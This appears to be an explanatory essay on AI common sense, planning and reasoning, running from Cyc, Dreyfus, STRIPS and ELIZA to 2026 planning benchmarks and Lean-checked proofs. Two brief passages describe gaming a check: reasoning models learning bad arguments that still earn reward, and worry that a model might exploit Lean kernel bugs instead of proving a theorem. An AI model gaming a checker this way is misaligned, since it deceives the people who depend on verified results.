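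*(some thoughts on frames, grounding symbols, and Cyc)*, a LessWrong post, describes Cyc as "quixotic" but suggests that its millions of rules might at least narrow down what its words mean, because the more logical structure a set of symbols has, the fewer things in the world the symbols could stand for. For instance, a rule that something true now will still be true a moment later fits being dead but not being happy. Searle would not have been persuaded, since the rules are themselves only more symbols.

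After four decades of work, Cyc was useful in certain businesses but lacked the everyday judgement of a child. It is the best available evidence on whether common sense can be written down, but it doesn't prove the task impossible, because a larger or better-organized effort might have done better.

### Dreyfus on know-how

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted this kind of failure in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and AI*, and again in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He thought that most of what people bring to everyday life is not knowledge of facts, so the number of facts was not the difficulty.

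Dreyfus distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. A learner driver follows rules about when to change gear, but an experienced driver changes gear without consulting a rule, usually can't say what the rule was, and would drive worse by trying to follow one. Dreyfus believed the same is true of judging how close to stand to a stranger or seeing what matters on entering a room. People can state facts about these things afterwards, but the facts make sense only to someone who already has the skill. He argued that this background know-how comes from having a body, needs and a culture, and that no set of symbols could capture it.

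Dreyfus combined this with an argument about relevance, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the pot, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now exposed. A programmer could write rules for what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then have to recognize which context it is in. To do that, it would have to notice the relevant features, and which features are relevant depends on a wider context, and so on. Dreyfus called this a "regress of contexts".

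AI researchers were at first rude about Hubert Dreyfus's claim that people don't think in rules. Several of his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology avoided having lunch with him, and Seymour Papert, a leading AI researcher there, arranged for him to play chess against a program, which beat him. They also had serious answers. John McCarthy held that a machine could represent knowledge in symbols even if people don't, just as a physicist can describe a thrown ball with equations the thrower has never seen. This answers Dreyfus's claim but leaves open whether anyone can find the right symbols.

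McDermott's practical answer to the regress was that people often overlook relevant things, as beginners at chess do, so a machine need not be perfect either. It can update the few facts its action obviously affects and leave the rest unchanged, which he called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The robot with the teacup would update the position of the cup and ignore any spoon that might be in it. Jerry Fodor, who had defended machine minds against Searle, objected that this doesn't explain how the machine decides where to stop looking. He thought almost anything might turn out to be relevant to almost anything else, and that this was a fundamental obstacle to a computational account of thought.

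Fodor's objection is strong against a program that finds relevant facts by consulting written rules about relevance, but weaker against computation in general. People usually stop searching for relevant facts at about the right point, and if brains do this by some physical process, a machine might do it by a similar one. In the 1970s, neither Dreyfus nor his critics had an example of a machine that learned to judge relevance without anyone writing the rules.

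### Learning common sense from text

Language models are such an example, at least for situations that people describe in words. In training, a model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a piece of text. Given "She dropped the wine glass on the kitchen tiles and it", an untrained model might rate "sang" as likely as "shattered". The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's settings to make the real next word more probable. After trillions of words, the model predicts well across a huge variety of everyday scenes, which it could not do without in some way reflecting how glasses, floors and people behave.

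No programmer writes a frame axiom at any stage. A good model will answer that the blue object is still blue in the garden and that the man in the Yale story is dead. It will also answer that Tweety can probably fly and, once told that Tweety is a penguin, that Tweety can't. The knowledge consists of many millions of numerical settings, which nobody can read as a list of facts.

This outcome supports Dreyfus's claim that researchers would not get everyday judgement by writing facts and rules into a machine, but it undermines his pessimism. Models acquired a good deal of that judgement without a body, which he would not have expected, and they learned it from text, where he thought it could not be found. Text does not teach the bodily skills he wrote about in the same way, since nobody learns to ride a bicycle by reading about it. Language models also have a drawback, which is that their answers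 may change with the wording of the question. An advice taker would have drawn the same conclusion from the same premises every time and could have shown its proof.

Text is an uneven record of the world because people mostly write down what is worth mentioning. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme, who named this "reporting bias", found in 2013 that a huge collection of text mentioned murdering more often than breathing, and inhaling several times as often as exhaling. A program that estimated frequencies by counting words would greatly overestimate how often people inhale relative to how often they exhale. Similarly, writers mention black sheep partly because most sheep are white. Larger collections help because they are more likely to include a text, such as a children's book, that says sheep are usually white. Training on pictures and video also helps. The bias is strongest for facts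 so obvious that nobody has a reason to state them, which are the facts Cyc's staff were trying to write down.

Familiar text can also mislead a model. In an old riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash and the father dies. The surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024 and 2025 people tried a version which states plainly that the surgeon is the boy's father, and several leading models still answered that the surgeon was his mother. The original riddle was so common in their training data that its answer outweighed the wording of the new version. People make the same kind of mistake when they are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark and don't notice that it should be Noah, though few would miss a detail stated as plainly as the one in the changed riddle.

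An everyday question spread online in February 2026: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? The software company Opper put this to 53 models, and 42 wrongly recommended walking, presumably because that is good advice for nearly every other errand of 50 metres. Only five models chose driving in all ten further trials. In a comparison survey of about 10,000 people, roughly 72% chose driving. McCarthy's seventeen premises would not have been enough to answer the question either, because they include a rule that a person who goes somewhere is then at that place, but no rule about the car going with him.

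### What the benchmarks measure

In a 2023 survey, the computer scientist Ernest Davis counted 139 tests of common sense for AI, 102 of which used only text, and warned that many were flawed. One of the oldest kinds, the Winograd schema, tests whether a system can identify what a pronoun refers to. A more common kind requires the model to choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

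HellaSwag, which Rowan Zellers and colleagues published in 2019, is the best-known test of that second kind. Each question gives the start of a scene and four possible continuations. People scored over 95%, and the best models of the time scored under 48%. By March 2023 GPT-4 had reached 95.3%, so the test could no longer distinguish the best models from people or from each other.

The HellaSwag benchmark may never have measured common sense very well. In *What the HellaSwag?* (2025), Pavel Chizhov and colleagues found questions with bad grammar, misleading descriptions, and more than one reasonable answer. They also had models choose among the four endings after removing the scene from each question or replacing it with lorem ipsum placeholder text. More than 65% of the models' choices stayed the same. A model that picks the same ending with and without the scene can't be judging what would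 sensibly happen next in it. Both high HellaSwag scores and the low scores of 2019 are therefore weak evidence of whether models have common sense.

Newer tests are designed to catch models that rely on familiar patterns. SimpleBench has about 200 multiple-choice questions with misleading details, such as an arithmetic problem about ice cubes that are in a hot frying pan and will have melted. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62% in mid-2025, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 76% that November. The human average was 84%, but only nine people took the test, so the eight-point gap doesn't mean much. A year later, the best models could correctly answer, on a single try, at least 96% of the questions in Humanity's First Exam, a set chosen to be easy for people.

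All of these tests have an answer key, so they depend on people agreeing about what common sense is. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts tested this in 2024 by asking 2,046 people about 4,407 claims. Agreement was highest for plainly worded factual statements about the physical world, and much lower for other kinds of claim. In 2025 they and Tuan Dung Nguyen compared language models with people on the same kind of claim, scoring each by how well its judgements matched those of the human group. Most models scored below the median person, and some smaller models did better than larger commercial ones. A model can therefore do very well on tests with fixed answers and still be mediocre at judging what other people consider obvious, a skill needed for tasks such as organizing a lunch or staffing a hotel reception.

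## Reasoning and planning

Reasoning means drawing conclusions that follow from, or are supported by, what is already known, and planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. Organizing a lunch, for example, takes sensible judgements, but the steps also have to come in an order that works. Since the 1950s, AI researchers have treated both reasoning and planning as a search through possible steps.

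### Searching for a proof

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956 to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's work on the foundations of mathematics. The program worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove. To prove that A implies C, for instance, it might find a known theorem that A implies B, and then try to prove that B implies C. If that failed, it looked for a different starting theorem. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter.

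A simpler method would be to generate every possible proof, starting with the shortest, until the right one turned up. Newell and his colleagues called this the British Museum algorithm, because it seemed about as sensible as waiting for monkeys at typewriters to reproduce all the books in the museum. If a proof takes twenty steps and there are ten possible steps at each point, there are 10^20 sequences to try, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years. A computer ten times as fast could handle only one more step in the same time.

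Heuristics, which are rules of thumb about which steps look promising, make such searches practical. If a heuristic reduces the ten choices at each point to two, only about a million sequences remain, and the same computer can check them in a thousandth of a second. Knowing one situation that the solution must pass through halfway helps almost as much, because two searches of ten steps each involve only 20 billion sequences, which the computer can check in twenty seconds. But a heuristic can rule out the one step that would have worked, so a program that relies on it may fail on a problem that has a solution.

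Newell, Shaw and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, used a heuristic that did not depend on the kind of problem. The program compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference between them, and chose an action known to reduce that kind of difference. If the action was not yet possible, making it possible became a new goal. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which driving would reduce, but his car won't start. It needs a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries, so his first step is to telephone the shop and say he needs one.

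The same program could work on logic exercises, the Tower of Hanoi and river-crossing puzzles. But only its method was general. For each new subject, someone had to describe the objects and actions and supply a table of which actions reduce which differences, and much of the intelligence went into preparing that table.

### Why search seemed to be enough

In a 1976 lecture, Newell and Simon proposed two hypotheses. The physical symbol system hypothesis holds that manipulating symbols is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. The heuristic search hypothesis holds that a symbol system solves problems by generating structures of symbols, such as proofs, chess positions or seating plans, and modifying them until one of them is a solution. If both hypotheses are right, a machine that can represent any problem and search efficiently needs no other kind of mechanism, even for common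 sense and language, which would be more symbols to search through.

Their evidence came partly from the programs and partly from psychology. They had people talk aloud while solving puzzles, and found that the people considered several possible steps, followed the most promising one and backed up at dead ends, much as the programs did. The experiments are good evidence about how people solve puzzles, but they provide little evidence about how people recognize a friend's voice or notice that a guest is offended, because logic exercises call for the kind of thinking that most resembles search.

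The roboticist Rodney Brooks attacked the claim that symbols are necessary. He built robots that moved around and avoided obstacles without a stored description of their surroundings, and argued in 1990 that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks raise a similar difficulty, since their knowledge consists of numbers that mostly do not stand for anything a person could name. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau pointed out in 1994 that stretching the word "symbol" to cover those numbers would make the hypothesis trivial, because any process that a digital computer can simulate would then count as symbol manipulation.

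Language models are evidence against the narrower claim that intelligence needs explicit symbols at every level. They don't completely refute it, because they became much better at hard problems once they wrote out their working in words and formulas, which are explicit symbols.

### A planning problem in full

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson gave planning its standard form in 1971 with STRIPS, a program for a robot called Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute. A STRIPS problem consists of the facts that are true at the start, a set of available actions, and the facts that should be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can perform it, a list of facts it adds, and a list of facts it deletes. In symbols, performing action $a$ in situation $s$ gives a new situation $s'$:

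$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a), \qquad \text{provided that } \mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$$

Here $s$ is the set of true facts, $\mathrm{pre}(a)$ contains the preconditions, and $\mathrm{del}(a)$ and $\mathrm{add}(a)$ are the delete and add lists. The formula removes the facts in $\mathrm{del}(a)$ from $s$ and then adds those in $\mathrm{add}(a)$. All other facts carry over, which is how STRIPS avoids the frame problem.

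The usual teaching example of planning is a hand that moves blocks on a table, one at a time. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, uses four actions. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table, X is clear, hand is empty | holding X | X is on the table, X is clear, hand is empty |
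| Put down X | holding X | X is on the table, X is clear, hand is empty | holding X |
| Stack X on Y | holding X, Y is clear | X is on Y, X is clear, hand is empty | holding X, Y is clear |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, X is clear, hand is empty | holding X, Y is clear | X is on Y, X is clear, hand is empty |

Suppose that block C is on top of A, and that A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

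| Step | Action | Position of the blocks | Clear | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | C on A; A and B on the table | B, C | empty |
| 1 | Unstack C from A | A and B on the table | A, B | holding C |
| 2 | Put down C | A, B and C on the table | A, B, C | empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | A and C on the table | A, C | holding B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B on C; A and C on the table | A, B | empty |
| 5 | Pick up A | B on C; C on the table | B | holding A |
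| 6 | Stack A on B | A on B; B on C; C on the table | A | empty |

This small problem, known as the Sussman anomaly, defeats a planner that deals with one part of the goal at a time. If it begins by getting A onto B, it then has to take A off to move B. If it begins by getting B onto C, it buries A at the bottom of a stack of three. The right plan starts on the first part, completes the second, and then finishes the first.

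Modern planners work out their own heuristics from the lists. A common method is to solve an easier version of the problem in which actions never delete anything. In the example, the hand would still count as empty while holding a block, so it would not need to put C down, and five actions would be enough. The planner uses five as its estimate of the remaining distance, close to the true figure of six, and repeats the calculation for each situation it might move to.

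### How hard planning can get

Each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of conceivable situations, so *n* facts allow 2^*n*. Describing three blocks takes sixteen facts: six about which block is on which, nine about whether each block is on the table, clear or in the hand, and one about whether the hand is empty. These facts give 65,536 combinations, but only 22 can occur, because the rules exclude the rest, such as A being on B while B is on A. The number of possible situations still grows very fast as blocks are added, and ten blocks can stand on a table in about 59 million arrangements.

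Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time. "Complete" means that a fast method for every STRIPS problem would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class, which few computer scientists believe possible. Some plans are also extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a pile of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes 2^*n* − 1 moves for *n* disks, so twenty disks take over a million.

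Bylander's result implies that no planner, whether a person, a search program or a language model, is likely to solve every such problem quickly, but particular problems may still be easy. In the blocks world, a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. This takes at most four actions per block, so even a thousand blocks need no more than 4,000 actions and little computation, although finding the shortest plan is hard.

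Everyday plans mostly resemble the easy version. Someone organizing a lunch can settle for any decent restaurant, change a booking that turns out badly, and reuse most of last year's arrangements. When such a plan is difficult, the cause is usually something Bylander's theorem doesn't cover, because in STRIPS the planner knows all the relevant facts and every action works as intended.

### How language models learned to reason

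A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and does a fixed amount of computation for each one. If it must answer a long problem immediately, it can do only one token's worth of computation before it starts its answer. If it writes out intermediate steps first, it can do more computation and use the results of earlier steps in later ones. By 2022 researchers had found that just asking large models to show their working improved their answers in arithmetic and logic. But the models were imitating the working in their training text, including its mistakes.

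The larger improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and its developers reward whatever succeeds. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model of this type, but the company published few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method for a similar model, R1, a few months later. In outline:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, each with its working and a final answer.
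2. A program checks the answers, by comparing them with a known answer or, for computer code, by running tests.
3. Training makes the text of the successful attempts more probable and the text of the unsuccessful ones less so.
4. The procedure repeats with a great many other problems.

DeepSeek scored each attempt against the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

In this formula $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward in the group is $\bar{r}$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the formula gives each right attempt about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a routine one. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from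 that problem.

Nobody has to tell the model how to reason. DeepSeek's early version learned to check its work and try other approaches because attempts that included these steps succeeded more often. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) guessed that o1 worked somewhat like AlphaGo, the program that learned to play the board game Go at champion level, but with pieces of reasoning as its moves. If so, the new models brought back a form of heuristic search, using a heuristic learned from experience where Newell and Simon would have had to write one. Because the reward usually depends only on the final answer, a model can also learn bad arguments that happen to reach the correct answer.

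### The block tests of 2022 to 2024

PlanBench gave language models block problems like the one above, described in ordinary English, to separate planning from memory. A model that produces a good plan for a birthday party may be recalling one it has read, but for a random arrangement of blocks it has to work out a plan, and a program can check the result. In one example, GPT-4 found a valid plan, but the plan took two blocks off their stacks when only one was in the way, so it used six actions instead of four.

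A disguised version of the test, called Mystery Blocksworld, kept the problems the same but replaced the words with misleading ones, so that picking up a block became "attacking" it. The change in wording makes no difference to conventional planners. Of the models available before o1, Meta's Llama 3.1 scored highest on 600 plain problems, at 62.6%, but no model reached 5% on the disguised ones. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems even when Valmeekam and colleagues told it how to translate the words back into blocks. This is strong evidence that the older models depended far more on familiar wording than on the structure of the problem.

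An early version of o1 then solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% of those in which random strings of characters replaced the words. On 110 larger problems, with up to twenty blocks and at least twenty actions, it solved 24%. Given 100 problems with no solution, it identified 27 as unsolvable and produced plans for 54. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up, found the same drop from plain to disguised wording in problems about delivering packages. A conventional planner called Fast Downward solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each, at essentially no cost, while o1 cost $42 per hundred problems.

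### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily larger, including block problems and the Tower of Hanoi. The reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on small puzzles. They did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving the models the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent the collapse. Many readers took these results as proof that the models' reasoning was a sham.

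Alex Lawsen replied within days that the tests were partly at fault, in a paper that listed the language model Claude as a co-author. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, more than the models could write out in one answer. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the scoring counted them as failures. Lawsen also reported that models did well when asked for a short program that would print the moves.

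The complaint about the impossible river crossings is clearly right. The complaint about length explains less, because some models were already failing at around ten disks, where the 1,023 moves needed would have fitted within the output limit. But failing this way doesn't show that a model isn't reasoning. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete all 1,023 moves in only about 36% of attempts. Most people would also slip somewhere in a thousand moves written without a break. The Apple researchers found that the models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure, which is a real weakness but much less than their title claimed.

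### Models against planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems. They took eight kinds of problem from a 2023 competition for planning programs and generated 45 new examples of each. The block problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The conventional planners had half an hour and one processor for each problem. Later versions of the paper include models from 2026.

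| System | Solved out of 360, plain wording | Solved out of 360, disguised wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (a standard planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

The disguised problems used random strings in place of names. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognized the underlying puzzle anyway, for instance by working out that a grid with things to push was the game Sokoban. It did this in four of the eight kinds of problem. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems in total than it did with the plain wording, so recognition can't account for most of its success.

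Gemini narrowly beat Scorpion Maidu overall, but their results differed widely between domains. Gemini solved all 45 problems in a domain about tightening nuts with spanners, where much the same actions repeat, while the planner solved 30. The planner was well ahead at directing planetary rovers, by 31 to 16, and at Sokoban, by 22 to 15. The models also used vastly more computing power and energy. The test accepted any valid plan, but Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one.

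These results overturn the conclusion that language models can't plan, at least for problems with fully stated rules. They also answer much of the Apple paper's argument. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for moving passengers in lifts, which is longer than the solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. This probably wasn't luck, since several of its other valid plans ran to more than 200 steps. PlanBench is now nearly too easy to be a useful test. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, averaged about 97% on four PlanBench problem sets, two of them disguised.

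### Whether a model needs an outside checker

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University and a co-author of PlanBench, has long argued that language models should not be relied on to verify their own plans. In his LLM-Modulo method, the model proposes a plan and a conventional program checks it action by action. If a precondition is not met, the program reports the error and the model tries again. Only a plan that passes reaches the user. With models from before o1, this method solved 82% of a subset of the block problems, and every plan it returned was correct. Valmeekam and colleagues considered such guarantees essential wherever a confident mistake could be dangerous.

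One reply is that the best models now need much less help. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* compared models working alone with the same models in a system that writes the problem in a formal planning language and passes it to a planner. With the system, GPT-5 mini's average score rose from 77% to 92%, but Gemini 3 Flash's rose by only 0.1 percentage points. The benefit evidently depends on the model and disappears as the model approaches a perfect score.

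A more serious difficulty is that a checker can only compare a plan with a formal description of the problem, and someone has to write that description. If the rules for a hotel kitchen omit the fact that the oven takes twenty minutes to heat, the checker will approve a plan that serves dinner late. A language model can write the description, but it may leave out the same fact. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) trained small models to write these descriptions and let them use error reports from a planner. More of their descriptions then led to a plan, but the paper cautions that success in the domains a model has practised does not necessarily carry over to others.

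Kambhampati was wrong to expect that models would remain poor planners without outside help, but he is still right that they cannot guarantee their plans are valid. Corrêa and colleagues used a checker to know which of Gemini's plans were valid, and a user without one would have had to trust them all. The reasoning models his critics cite also partly support his idea, because they acquired their skill from training in which a program checked their answers.

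### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematical proofs can be checked unusually strictly with Lean, a programming language in which people or machines can write proofs precisely enough for a computer to verify every step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates Lean to 2013 and describes it as a way to avoid the repeated manual checking in which mathematicians often find errors. A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof, regardless of how the author found it or whether the author is a person.

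In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can ever break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents, directed by mathematicians, showed that it can by finding a case in which the equations "blow up". The agents took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026), and OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof.

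The release of 6 October may be a better guide to everyday ability. OpenAI published hundreds of new results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT's most powerful setting. Counts of the results range from 377 to 706, presumably because people disagree about what counts as one result.

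On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Four days later OpenAI argued in a 111-page paper that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, which would mean that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 operations. Many experts had expected the exponent to be 2. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that a computer has checked part of the proof.

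Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and he published no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day after establishing four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it.
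2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent tools.
4. The proof is valid, according to several checkers written by different people in different programming languages.

The last check mattered because, as Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche*, AI models had become very good at finding bugs during the year, including some in Lean's kernel. People worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had just written a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and it accepted Alpöge's theorem.

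Few people expected this. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis. Experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that another million-dollar problem would be solved by the end of the year.

In formal reasoning, AI systems have therefore reached and in places passed the level of the best human specialists. The proofs differ in how much people contributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a report by the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasts October's single prompts with Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. The machine did not produce the Riemann proof alone, but the October results show that a machine can often succeed with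 very little guidance. The checks establish only that the theorem is true. Mathematicians will need much longer to understand why the proof works, which is usually what they most want from a proof.

### Why open plans are further behind

Williams raises the possibility that AI models could master the hardest mathematics and still have trouble organizing a wedding or making a podcast. This would have astonished Simon and Newell's generation, who considered mathematics the highest form of human thought and believed almost anyone could arrange a wedding.

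Training accounts for much of the difference. A model can attempt a million mathematics problems in a day and have each answer checked immediately. Wedding plans cannot be tested at that scale, and the result of each one arrives months later, depends on the weather and the guests, and has no agreed score. Developers can ask people or other models to grade written plans, but this rewards plans that seem good to the grader, even if they would not work in practice.

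A checker is just as valuable after training. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one valid proof, and Lean can identify it. Five hundred wedding plans are of little use to a couple who can't tell which will work. Mistakes also do less harm in mathematics, since a failed proof wastes only computing time, while a couple who book a caterer for the wrong date may lose their deposit.

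The statement of a theorem contains everything the solver is allowed to use, but a wedding planner never gets a complete list of the relevant facts. Bar-Hillel raised this objection in 1958 to McCarthy's example of planning a trip to the airport, and better search does not resolve it. The planner has to find out that two guests are recently divorced, or know enough to ask. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover, tests a simple form of this skill of finding missing information.

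A less flattering explanation, probably true in part, is that AI companies chose to work on mathematics and programming because progress there is easy to measure and impressive to announce. Models may also be better at open planning than anyone has shown, because without an answer key it is hard to test as well as to train. But this can't be the whole explanation, because companies would earn far more from a reliable planner of ordinary business than from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

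It is still uncertain how far skills learned on checkable problems carry over to the rest of life. The planning results are mildly encouraging, since models trained largely on mathematics and code also became good at problems about directing lifts and stacking blocks, even when the problems used names the models had never seen. But those problems came with a full set of rules and a program to check the answers.

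## Understanding language

Everyday language, unlike a planning test, leaves a great deal unstated, because people omit what they expect the reader to know. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the critic of McCarthy's airport example, based an argument against machine translation on this fact. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he imagined a passage in which a boy called Little John looks for his toy box and finds it. The passage continues, "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator into most languages has to choose between them. Readers choose the playpen without noticing the alternative, because they know that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could do the same.

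Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research on machine translation, thought a machine could settle such cases by looking at enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already know about the world. The passage about Little John, for example, doesn't give the size of anything.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why they could not give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

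He also warned against taking comfort from partial success. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible translations if many of its words are ambiguous. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, 81 (3^4) translations remain. Choosing among these depends on knowledge, and he expected it to take many times more effort than eliminating all the others. He therefore recommended that machines produce drafts for human editors. By 1962 Bar-Hillel was reporting a growing view that fully automatic translation would "never approach" the quality of qualified human translators. Oettinger (1963) called the critique too well known to repeat and agreed with its main outlines.

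Bar-Hillel was right that a dictionary and a grammar are not enough, but he had not considered that a machine might acquire encyclopedic knowledge without anyone compiling it. A good language model now translates his sentence correctly by combining the surrounding words, as Weaver suggested, with what it has learned from far more text than any encyclopedia contains.

### ELIZA and SHRDLU

Two programs of the 1960s took opposite approaches to the missing knowledge. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did without it. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained the method, which is roughly as follows:

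1. The program scans the user's sentence for keywords, such as "you" or "mother", and picks the one with the highest rank.
2. It tries the templates that belong to that keyword. One template for "you" matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me".
3. The template divides the sentence into parts. "It seems that you hate me" becomes "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
4. A second rule builds the reply from a stock phrase and the third part: "What makes you think I hate you".
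5. If the sentence has no keyword, the program makes a vague remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

The program has no information about hatred, and any other word in the same position would produce the same kind of reply. *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Winograd, 1974) gives the example of a rule that answers "I am very lonely" with "How long have you been very lonely?" and "I am therefore I think" with "How long have you been therefore you think".

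Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA, so they read understanding into its replies.

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970. He thought a program had to know its subject to use language properly, but he wrote in *Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973) that it was "clearly folly at this point" to try to give a program everything a person knows. He therefore gave SHRDLU complete knowledge of a very small subject, a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids, a box and a robot arm. This setting was much like the blocks world that researchers use to test planners.

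SHRDLU turned each phrase into a small program and ran it on its list of facts about the table. For "a red cube which supports a pyramid", the program had these steps:

1. Find a block.
2. Check that it is red.
3. Check that its sides are equal, which makes it a cube.
4. Find a pyramid.
5. Check that the block supports the pyramid. If any check fails, go back and try another object.

The same few steps could be part of a command to move the cube, a question about it, or a new fact to store.

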